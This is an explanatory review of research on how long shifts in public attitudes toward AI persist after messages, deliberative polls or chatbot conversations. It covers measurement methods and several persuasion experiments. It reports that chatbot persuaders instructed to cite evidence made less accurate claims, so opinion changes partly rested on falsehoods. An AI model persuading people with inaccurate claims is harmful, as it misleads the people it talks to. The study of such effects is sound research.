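# How long changes in public attitudes toward AI last after persuasion or deliberation

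## What counts as a lasting change of attitude, and how is it measured?

Public attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) are what ordinary people believe and feel about AI systems, and how they are inclined to act toward them. Researchers track these attitudes with surveys and run experiments to find out what changes them. In these experiments, people read an argument, talk to a chatbot or spend a weekend in briefings and discussion, and then give their opinions. The usual design cannot show how long any change lasts. In a typical survey experiment, as Coppock (2017) describes it in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, researchers collect background information, deliver the message and record the outcome within a few minutes.

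A change counts as lasting if people who went through persuasion or deliberation still differ, on a later survey, from comparable people who did not. Researchers have not agreed on how much later that survey should be. They have followed up after three days, ten days and ten months, so a claim that an effect "persists" means little without the interval.

### Attitudes and non-attitudes

The psychologist Louis Thurstone defined an attitude as the intensity of a person's positive or negative feeling about an object, such as a person, a slogan or an idea. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the field, found no basic disagreement with this definition among researchers. More recent work separates what people think about an object from how they feel about it and how they behave toward it. Surveys about AI mostly ask what people think. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law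 and colleagues, 2025) looked at 189 public opinion studies and found that 88% of the questions concerned knowledge and beliefs, 7% behaviour and 4% emotion. A reported change of attitude toward AI is therefore usually a change in what people say they think, and it is unclear whether they also feel or act differently.

People sometimes answer survey questions about which they have no real attitude. The political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* used a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. Gradual changes in attitude could not explain this, because people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did.

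Converse proposed that some people held a fixed opinion while the rest had none and made up answers on the spot, which survey researchers call non-attitudes. If so, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, and their 1958 answer should not help predict their 1960 answer. The data fit this prediction almost perfectly on a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. The fit was looser on other questions, and Converse allowed for a small group who had really changed their minds.

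Other analysts of the same interviews, including Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson, blamed unstable answers on vague questions rather than a lack of opinions. Smith thought the division into fixed opinions and pure guesses was too sharp, because some people understand the question and form a sincere view on the spot. But some people do guess. In a 1978 experiment that asked Americans to place themselves between liberal and conservative, 4.7% said "don't know" when the interviewer did not mention that option, and 22.4% did when the interviewer mentioned it.

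Even people who understand a question sometimes give different answers on different days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and included the same six pairs of patients in every session over up to two weeks. Although nobody tried to persuade them, participants departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often on the harder pairs.

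This worry is greater for AI than for taxes or schools. "AI" can mean a chatbot, a driverless car or a facial recognition camera, and a person may have one in mind in March and another in June. Dreksler and colleagues add that researchers have done little to test whether their questions measure anything consistently, and that many surveys assume respondents are familiar with AI without checking. Growing familiarity should reduce the problem, but some people still know much less about AI than others. If someone has no view on, say, licensing AI models, an experimenter's message may be the only thing they have ever heard on the subject. The message can easily shift that person's answer, but the shift is poor evidence that they have formed an attitude.

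### Three ways of moving opinion

The simplest form of persuasion is a one-way message, such as an article, an advertisement or a paragraph of argument. Framing experiments use such messages. They give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same issue, so that researchers can trace differences in the groups' answers to the wording. In a two-way conversation, the persuader, who can now be a chatbot, can respond to what the person says. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a research survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change attitudes, beliefs or behaviour "in a specified direction".

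Organised deliberation is not designed to move opinion in a particular direction. It usually takes the form of a mini-public, a group of ordinary people chosen at least partly by lot who learn about an issue and discuss it. The aim is a considered judgment, an opinion formed after learning the facts and weighing the arguments on several sides. Two kinds of mini-public matter most for AI.

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Organisers poll a random sample of the population before sending out briefing papers with arguments on each side. They then bring the sample together, usually for a weekend. Fishkin and Luskin describe another questionnaire on arrival. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and draft questions, which they put to experts and politicians who disagree with one another. At the end, everyone answers the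 original questions again. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the changes represent the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become more informed and engaged.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports on "America in One Room", which brought 523 registered American voters to a hotel in Dallas in September 2019. From Thursday to Sunday, they met in ninety-minute sessions, alternating between groups of about thirteen and plenary meetings. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the event. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questionnaire at home. The researchers surveyed both groups three more times, starting ten months later, but repeated the policy questions only in the first of those surveys.

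A citizens' assembly takes longer and ends with members writing joint recommendations. According to DemocracyNext's guide *Before the Assembly*, organisers need at least two months to win a commitment from a public authority and design the event, and perhaps two more to run the lottery. For the lottery, they draw people at random, then select from them a group that matches the population on characteristics such as age and sex. Members hear from and question experts and advocates, some of whom they may choose themselves, then deliberate with facilitators, in small groups and all together. The authority should have publicly promised to respond to their recommendations or act on them. The OECD's guidance, *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making*, recommends at least four full days in person. In an OECD study of deliberative processes of all kinds, Chwalisz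 reports an average of 3.7 days of meetings over 6.6 weeks.

Lasting change is harder to measure after an assembly than after a deliberative poll. A deliberative poll gives each person a score before and after deliberation, and a later survey can repeat the question. An assembly produces a text that its members agreed on together. Unless the organisers also survey members individually, there is no baseline for measuring how each member's attitudes changed.

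### Measuring what remains

The immediate effect is the change in opinion right after the message, conversation or event, minus the change in a control group of comparable people who answer the same surveys but do not take part. A follow-up wave is a later survey of the same people, and the later effect is calculated from it in the same way. The retention share is the later effect divided by the immediate effect.

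*Immediate effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)*

*Later effect = (treated at follow-up − treated before) − (control at follow-up − control before)*

*Retention share = later effect ÷ immediate effect*

Take an invented case, in which a survey scores support for a new AI law from 0 to 100.

| | Before | Right after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 50 | 62 | 57 |
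| Control group | 50 | 52 | 55 |
| Effect | | 10 | 2 |

The treated group initially rose 12 points and the control group 2, so the immediate effect is 10 points. After six months, the treated group is 7 points above its starting level and the control group 5, so the remaining effect is 2 points and the retention share is 20%. Without a control group, an analyst would have divided 7 by 12 and concluded that 58% of the change had lasted, even though most of those 7 points would have occurred without the treatment.

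A retention share can be low because treated people moved back toward their old opinions, which is called reversion, or because the control group moved in the same direction as the treatment. Both happened here. The treated group fell from 62 to 57, while the control group rose from 52. Had the control group stayed at 52, the later effect would have been 5 points and the retention share 50%.

Attitudes toward AI do drift in this way. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their average score for positive attitudes toward AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65, and their average score for negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17. If someone had run a workshop for these people during that time without a control group, they could have wrongly concluded that it reduced the participants' fears or enthusiasm.

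Subtracting one group's change from the other's is called difference-in-differences. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups start out equal on average, so researchers can just compare their later scores, as Coppock does. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, cite earlier evidence that, even with random assignment, asking the question beforehand as well makes estimates much more precise without biasing them. Without random assignment, the subtraction is essential, and it assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, people who give up a weekend to discuss AI would have started reading about it anyway.

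Coppock also objects to saying that an effect "persists" only if the later estimate is statistically significant. In one experiment by James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson, a message raised support for a bill by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, and ten days later the estimate was 0.41. Because only about half the sample came back, the later estimate was not statistically distinguishable from either zero or 0.71.

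### What can mislead

Attrition, the loss of participants between waves, makes an estimate less precise and can also bias it. Of the 1,410 people who took part in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five. People who stay to the end of such a study are probably more patient or more interested than the rest, so the result may hold only for people like them. If different kinds of people drop out of each group, the comparison between the groups is also biased.

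Tappin and Hewitt (2021), in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, show how to deal with people dropping out between surveys. They told some Americans where Donald Trump and Barack Obama stood on five policies, and asked for opinions again three days later. Of the 854 people who finished the first survey, 773 (91%) finished the second. The researchers used only the people who had answered both, so that both surveys covered the same people. They also checked whether dropouts had come evenly from the group that saw party positions and the group that didn't. On foreign aid they had not, since 63 of the 92 dropouts had seen no party position on that issue and 29 had. The researchers ran the analysis again without foreign aid, and once more with adjustments for people's background characteristics, and the results held.

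Regression to the mean is harder to spot. An extreme answer is often partly due to chance, so a person who gives one will tend to give a milder one next time, even if their attitude hasn't changed. A researcher who follows up only the people who moved most after reading a message will see them move back, and may mistake this for forgetting. Regression to the mean can also be mistaken for an effect of deliberation. At America in One Room, people who began on the conservative side tended to move left and people who began on the liberal side tended to move right, which regression to the mean would also produce. The control group's opinions hardly changed, which is reassuring because regression to the mean should have moved its more extreme members toward the middle too.

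Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants. If they do so just after reading the message but not later, this inflates the measured immediate effect and makes the retention share too low. The retention share can also be too high if people remember their earlier answer and repeat it to be consistent. Tappin and Hewitt tested for this by not asking some respondents for any opinion in the first survey, so that they had no earlier answer to repeat. The researchers found no sign that the effect was weaker in this group three days later.

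The retention share, which is the later effect divided by the immediate effect, becomes unreliable when the immediate effect is small. If the immediate effect is 10 points, give or take 1.5, and the later effect is 5, the share lies between 43% and 59%. If the immediate effect is 1 point with the same margin of error, and the later effect is also 1, the true immediate effect could be 2.5, for a share of 40%, or −0.5, for a share of −200%. As the true immediate effect approaches zero, the share grows without limit. Coppock discards the most extreme half per cent of simulated results at each end before calculating the uncertainty, and chose several experiments to repeat partly because their immediate effects had been large and precise. That is sensible, but it means the resulting retention shares describe messages that worked well initially.

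Even a trustworthy retention share describes a group average, so it cannot show whether individuals kept their change. Coppock imagines a message that moves half the sample by one point at first but has no effect on them later, while the other half does not respond at first but later moves by one point. The average effect is half a point both times, so the retention share is 100%, even though no one who changed at first kept that change. The Americans Converse studied were an extreme case, since Smith notes that the totals on each side barely moved between surveys while many individuals switched sides. Follow-up surveys cannot fully resolve this, because measuring how much of an effect one person kept would require observing that person both with and without the message at both dates.

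## How much do messages about AI change people's views, and for how long?

Reading a single paragraph about AI can change how people answer questions about it a few minutes later. In the clearest results from randomised experiments, answers shifted by 3% to 15% of the length of the answer scale. It is unclear how much of this change lasts, because participants in the main experiments answered questions in only one sitting. Any estimate of how much it fades has to come from research on other topics, mainly political advertising.

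### Warnings about extinction

Some critics think that warnings about human extinction distract people from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The 10,800 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys.

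Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone. All participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are and how much they would matter. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

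| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause extinction-type risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
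| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five, and did not reduce concern about present harms, judging by the usual p-value cut-off of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upward because they tested 69 hypotheses, and some would have looked true by luck.

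One result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study found a small difference in the opposite direction, so the drop was probably due to chance. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

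This answers the simplest version of the critics' worry, that people who read about extinction will immediately dismiss bias and job losses. The critics also worry about how newspapers and governments divide their attention over years, which a study using five headlines and a questionnaire cannot test. A survey respondent can rate two dangers as serious, but a parliamentary committee that spends months on one has less time for the other.

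Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested stronger messages. They gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared its potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the reading changed people's answers than if it did not, was 147,324 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Although the articles were about catastrophic risks, the evidence that they changed views on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive.

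The result for safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that topic before and after the reading, and they compared the 97 readers only with their own earlier answers. If the later questions tended to draw more pessimistic answers, measured confidence would have fallen even if the reading had no effect. The result for AI's effect on society is based on one simple question and does not have this problem. Both results come from careful readers, because the researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

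The other 718 participants read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, in versions with or without human terms for the technology. One version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to people's views. An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, did find a difference when the framing expressed an opinion. People who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as "Pandora's box". Pictures had no effect, even those of menacing AIs from films. Readers seem to respond to claims about whether AI is good or dangerous, and much less to the vocabulary or illustrations around them.

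### AI and the environment

The largest shifts came from reading a single paragraph about energy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive paragraph, a negative paragraph or no text. The positive group read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative group read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. Half the readers saw the claims credited to a scientist and half to a news article, but the source made almost no difference.

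Participants then gave their own views on scales from −100 to 100. The control group's average view of AI's effect on the environment was slightly positive, at 8.5.

| Outcome | Positive paragraph | Negative paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8* | −10.5 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | −4.2* | +5.4 |
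| Government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| I will use chatbots more | −0.6* | −9.3 |

*\* Not statistically significant. All figures are differences from the control group.*

When asked what the paragraph implied about AI and the environment, readers of the positive version answered above 70 on average and readers of the negative version below −70. Their own opinions moved only about a third of the way from the control group's average toward those figures, so they were not simply repeating the text.

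The effect was also smaller on questions further from the paragraph's subject. The positive paragraph, which was about buildings, raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15 points. The negative paragraph moved beliefs about the environment by 29 points but views on regulation by only 5. The 5-point change is the better measure of whether messages change what the public wants from government.

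People who had read either paragraph rated themselves 4 to 5 points less informed about AI and the environment than people who had read nothing. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that their respondents had not previously reconciled AI's energy use with its possible savings. If so, many were forming an opinion for the first time, and another paragraph may undo that opinion as easily as the first one created it. The researchers list how long these effects last as a question for future work.

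People who already know the arguments are harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read short pieces on AI safety, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Which messages people prefer

The quickest way for campaigners to find out which argument works best is to ask people to compare several. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did this with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

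Of the six themes, messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24 and last or second to last in most other groups. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want a public movement for AI regulation, conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms and not mention extinction.

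That goes further than the method allows, because the test measures which messages people prefer, not whether the messages change their views. Each question produces one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" vote, so the scores average about zero whether the messages changed everyone's views or no one's. The researchers had no control group and did not measure opinions of AI before showing the messages. Hoes and Gilardi did have a control group, and their headlines about extinction made people see AI as more dangerous. The findings are compatible, since a message can have that effect without seeming like a good reason to sign a petition.

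Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which was about zero without it. The jobs messages did well, but they may not lead people to act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about employment but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

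Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) also suggests that concrete messages persuade better than abstract ones. Engagious, a message-testing firm, first tried a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In a second round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and reported "a sizable persuasive effect". But the full extent of the incident had become public between the two rounds, so the second audience may have been more worried before the script began.

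In a pilot study that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion board, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks and were then asked whether their views had changed. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These percentages are far higher than the experiments above would suggest. They may overstate the change, because participants had to recall their earlier views and may have wanted to please the researcher.

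### Before and after, without a control group

It is better to ask people the same question before and after they see a message. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, did this when it tested news coverage in April 2023. It showed 350 Americans one of seven articles or videos, with 50 people per item. The average estimate of the risk of extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item, and average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. By the group's measure of awareness, 52% of those who saw an item from *The Economist* became more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with about 30% for Fox News.

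The Observatory attributed this difference to trust in the outlets. But the items also had different content, and with 50 people in each group, *The Economist* was only two people ahead of the next items, which were at 48%. The tests are also dated, since only about 12% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing anything, and few audiences today would be hearing the idea for the first time. The Observatory acknowledged that it examined only short-term effects and recommended following people over time.

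*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used the same before-and-after design to survey the audience at a public event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, one of the two researchers, was also the speaker. He heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, and he gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The other researcher, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience questioned him for another 13.

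Before and after, attendees estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies go on developing it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, the smallest increase possible in that part of the scale. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares reported the midpoint of each, so the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher one the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

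The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book with that title, and their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. Ninety-three per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The result is therefore weak evidence of how voters in general would react. Their views might change more, because they start out less worried, or less, because they are less inclined to listen. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees answered both surveys, and if those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to skip the second, the average change is too high even for this audience.

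The study also had no control group, but the talk probably did cause the change. Hardly any news could have reached the audience in an hour. People do change their answers at random, but random changes would split more evenly than 29 to 6. Regression to the mean cannot explain the change either, because the average began in the middle of the scale.

Social pressure is harder to rule out. Attendees answered the speaker's survey just after listening to him argue for an hour that AI will probably kill everyone. The survey was anonymous, which reduces the pressure, but some may still have given the answer that seemed to fit the occasion. The event probably raised the stated estimates of about a third of respondents that evening. To learn more, the organisers could have allotted seats by lottery, surveyed the people who missed out, and had someone unconnected with the event question both groups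 again a month later. But they collected no personal details, so they had no obvious way to find the same people again.

People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who said they had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This fits with AI experts' weak response to safety readings. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people whose estimates had just jumped might have been more willing to admit they had known little.

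### How quickly might the effects fade?

None of the main experiments surveyed the same people again later, so nobody can calculate a retention share from them. Hoes and Gilardi let no one take part in more than one of their studies. Hou and colleagues and Brodeur and colleagues tested each person in a single session. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covers three "waves" of message tests with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023, but each wave surveyed different people.

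One experiment checked for effects months later, though on behaviour rather than attitudes. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), researchers gave German tax advisers information about how far AI could automate jobs in their field, and tracked whether their firms advertised vacancies between April and August 2025. The information made no detectable difference, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than half a percentage point. It had not changed the advisers' hiring plans at the time of the survey either, so the result is not evidence that an effect faded.

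Political advertising is the best comparison, because researchers have tracked its effects day by day. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues worked with Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign at the start of his 2006 re-election race. The campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio. The researchers randomized when the television advertisements started in each media market and how many ran, while pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. Support for Perry rose sharply where the advertisements were running, but most of the gain disappeared within a week or two.

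*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) found a partial exception to this rapid fading in a study of advertising in the 2000 presidential election and in state and congressional races in 2006. Most of the effect again vanished quickly, but part of it lasted at least six weeks in the presidential race. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) reviewed 49 field experiments. Campaigns that reached voters months early often seemed to persuade them, but the effect had worn off by election day.

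These results are a rough guide at best. Voters choosing a governor usually have a party loyalty to fall back on, but few people have anything comparable on AI's electricity use. People will also keep hearing competing claims about AI, which may cancel out the original message or revive it. In some survey experiments on policy questions, effects have faded more slowly than in the Texas study. In the experiment by Druckman and Nelson that Coppock reanalysed, 58% of the immediate effect remained after ten days, though with a wide margin of error. If the same share remained for the paragraphs about AI and energy, the negative paragraph's effect on environmental beliefs would fall from 29 points to 17 after ten days, and its effect on support for regulation from 5 points to 3.

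A follow-up survey could easily detect the 17-point effect, but probably not the 3-point one. With more than 2,000 people, Brodeur and colleagues could only narrowly distinguish the original 5-point effect from zero. Because precision improves with the square root of the sample size, detecting an effect half as large with the same confidence takes about four times as many people, or more than 8,000, all of whom would have to come back for the second survey.

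## How much of the effect of a conversation with a chatbot survives?

Researchers who study persuasion by chatbots have often questioned the same people again weeks or months later, which shows how much of the immediate effect remained. Most of this work is about subjects other than AI, including British policy, an American election, conspiracy theories and psychology myths. On policy questions, about two-fifths of the immediate effect remained after one month and about a seventh after five to ten months. A few studies on other subjects found no fading, but none of them followed participants for more than two months.

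The policy results are the best available guide to how long a chatbot's effect on someone's views about AI regulation might last. Whether the government should license AI models is a policy question, like those about housing or immigration in the studies. But fewer people have a settled view on AI licensing, so a change of opinion might fade faster, because nothing supports it, or more slowly, because there is no old view to return to.

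Attitudes toward AI are also difficult to study this way because the chatbot is an example of the thing people are judging. After an experiment on psychology myths, Corbett and Tangen (2025, *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*) asked participants how much they trusted generative AI. People who had just chatted with a bot gave ratings about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than people who had read a textbook passage. The gap was about the same whether the chat was about a myth or something like cats and dogs. A friendly chat about pets, which many of these studies give their control groups, would therefore be a poor control in a study of attitudes toward AI. Corbett and Tangen asked about trust only once, so nobody knows how long the extra half point lasted.

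### Policy opinions after one month

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue for. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

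One month after the first experiment, the researchers followed up with people who had talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the immediate effect remained in a set of conversations covering ten issues, and 42% in a set covering a much wider range.

Some participants in the same experiment read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The conversation was 2.94 points (41%) more persuasive than the message, which implies immediate effects of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. If about two-fifths of the conversation's effect remained a month later, that would be about 4 points, more than half of the message's immediate effect.

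The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence, but this instruction also made some of the best persuaders less accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under others. A change of opinion that lasts a month can therefore be based partly on false information.

### Policy opinions after five to ten months

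*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It compared the persuasiveness of AI models with that of ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The control group chatted with a bot about a neutral topic.

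In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back. Of the 4,055 people in the three experiments on policy opinions, 2,782 (69%) rated their views again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The AI's remaining effect was small but distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3 points), while the human persuaders' effect was not (−1.1 to 1.9).

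By these figures, 14% of the AI's immediate effect and 5% of the human persuaders' effect remained, but this does not show that AI's effects fade more slowly. Even if the immediate effects were known exactly, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 26% for AI and from 0% to 26% for humans. There is better evidence that AI kept some of its lead over the human persuaders, which was 5.6 points on the day and still 1.5 points later (interval 0.5 to 2.4).

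The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and nearly a third of participants did not answer it. But people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers adjusted for dropouts.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to attribute to inattention or a wish to please the researchers. That is a good reason to think the 1.9 points that remained were real, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared. Some of those may have been politeness toward the chatbot after a quarter of an hour of hearing its case. If so, more than 14% of the real change in opinion lasted.

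A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI, a professional canvasser or a neutral bot, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and neither effect was detectable. The AI group then gave 1.4 pence more than the canvassers' group, with an interval from 2.2 pence less to 5 pence more. Since the original gap was 14.7 pence, at least two-thirds of the AI's advantage had probably disappeared.

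A charity may not mind if the effect of a conversation fades, because it keeps the money it raised on the day. Fading matters more when the persuader wants something months later, such as a vote or a response to a public consultation. It would matter less if people had the same kind of conversation every week, as regular chatbot users might, but nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen an effect.

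### Voters after one month

In late summer 2024, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump bot moved almost four points toward him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris bot moved about 2.3 points toward her, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More than a month later, 84% of participants answered the questions again.

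The study's main estimate is that about a third of the effect persisted. Lin and colleagues measured how well each person's change of opinion during the conversation predicted the change that remained a month later, allowing for where the person started. This differs from the retention shares used so far because it does not compare the people who heard the case for Harris with those who heard the case for Trump. The result was 0.34, where 1 would mean that the changes lasted in full and 0 that none remained. It fell to 0.25 when the researchers assumed that everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original opinion.

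They chose this method because a faded effect is hard to detect by comparing groups. In their simulations, the method found a statistically significant effect in 85% of scenarios, compared with 41% for a group comparison. But in the simulations the chatbot caused every immediate change in a person's answer, whereas real answers also vary at random. Even if the conversation did nothing and people's answers varied slightly around a fixed opinion, the second answer would help to predict the third, because two imperfect measurements of an opinion are better than one. The method could therefore give a figure close to 0.5 for a conversation that had no effect.

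Lin and colleagues also compared the groups directly. On candidate preference, this gave a retention share of 26%, not far from the other estimate, but the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. On voting intentions, the two methods disagreed:

| | Effect right after | Effect a month later | Retention share from group comparison | Persistence by the researchers' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
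| Would vote for Harris | 3.1 points | 3.0 points | 97% | 50% |
| Would vote for Trump | 2.2 points | 0.04 points | 2% | 63% |

The researchers' method gave its higher figure for the outcome on which the two groups no longer differed. The later effects have margins of error of about 2.5 points, so neither 97% nor 2% is reliable. Still, the figures show how much a claim about persistence can depend on how persistence is calculated.

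In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) treat the third of the effect that survived as an answer to critics who think such shifts are volatile and inconsequential. It is only a partial answer, because an effect of two or three points shrank to about one within weeks. Vargiu and Nai also point out that people outside an experiment can choose whether to talk to a political chatbot, and that they hear many competing messages.

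### Studies that found little or no fading

The best-known claim that a chatbot's effects last comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to each person. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the researchers concluded that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months" (quoted in Nieman Lab).

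The study's public data archive has included correction data since September 2026, and its summary now lists 2,044 people in the main analyses. The original figures predate that correction, so the claim that the effect did not fade at all deserves some caution.

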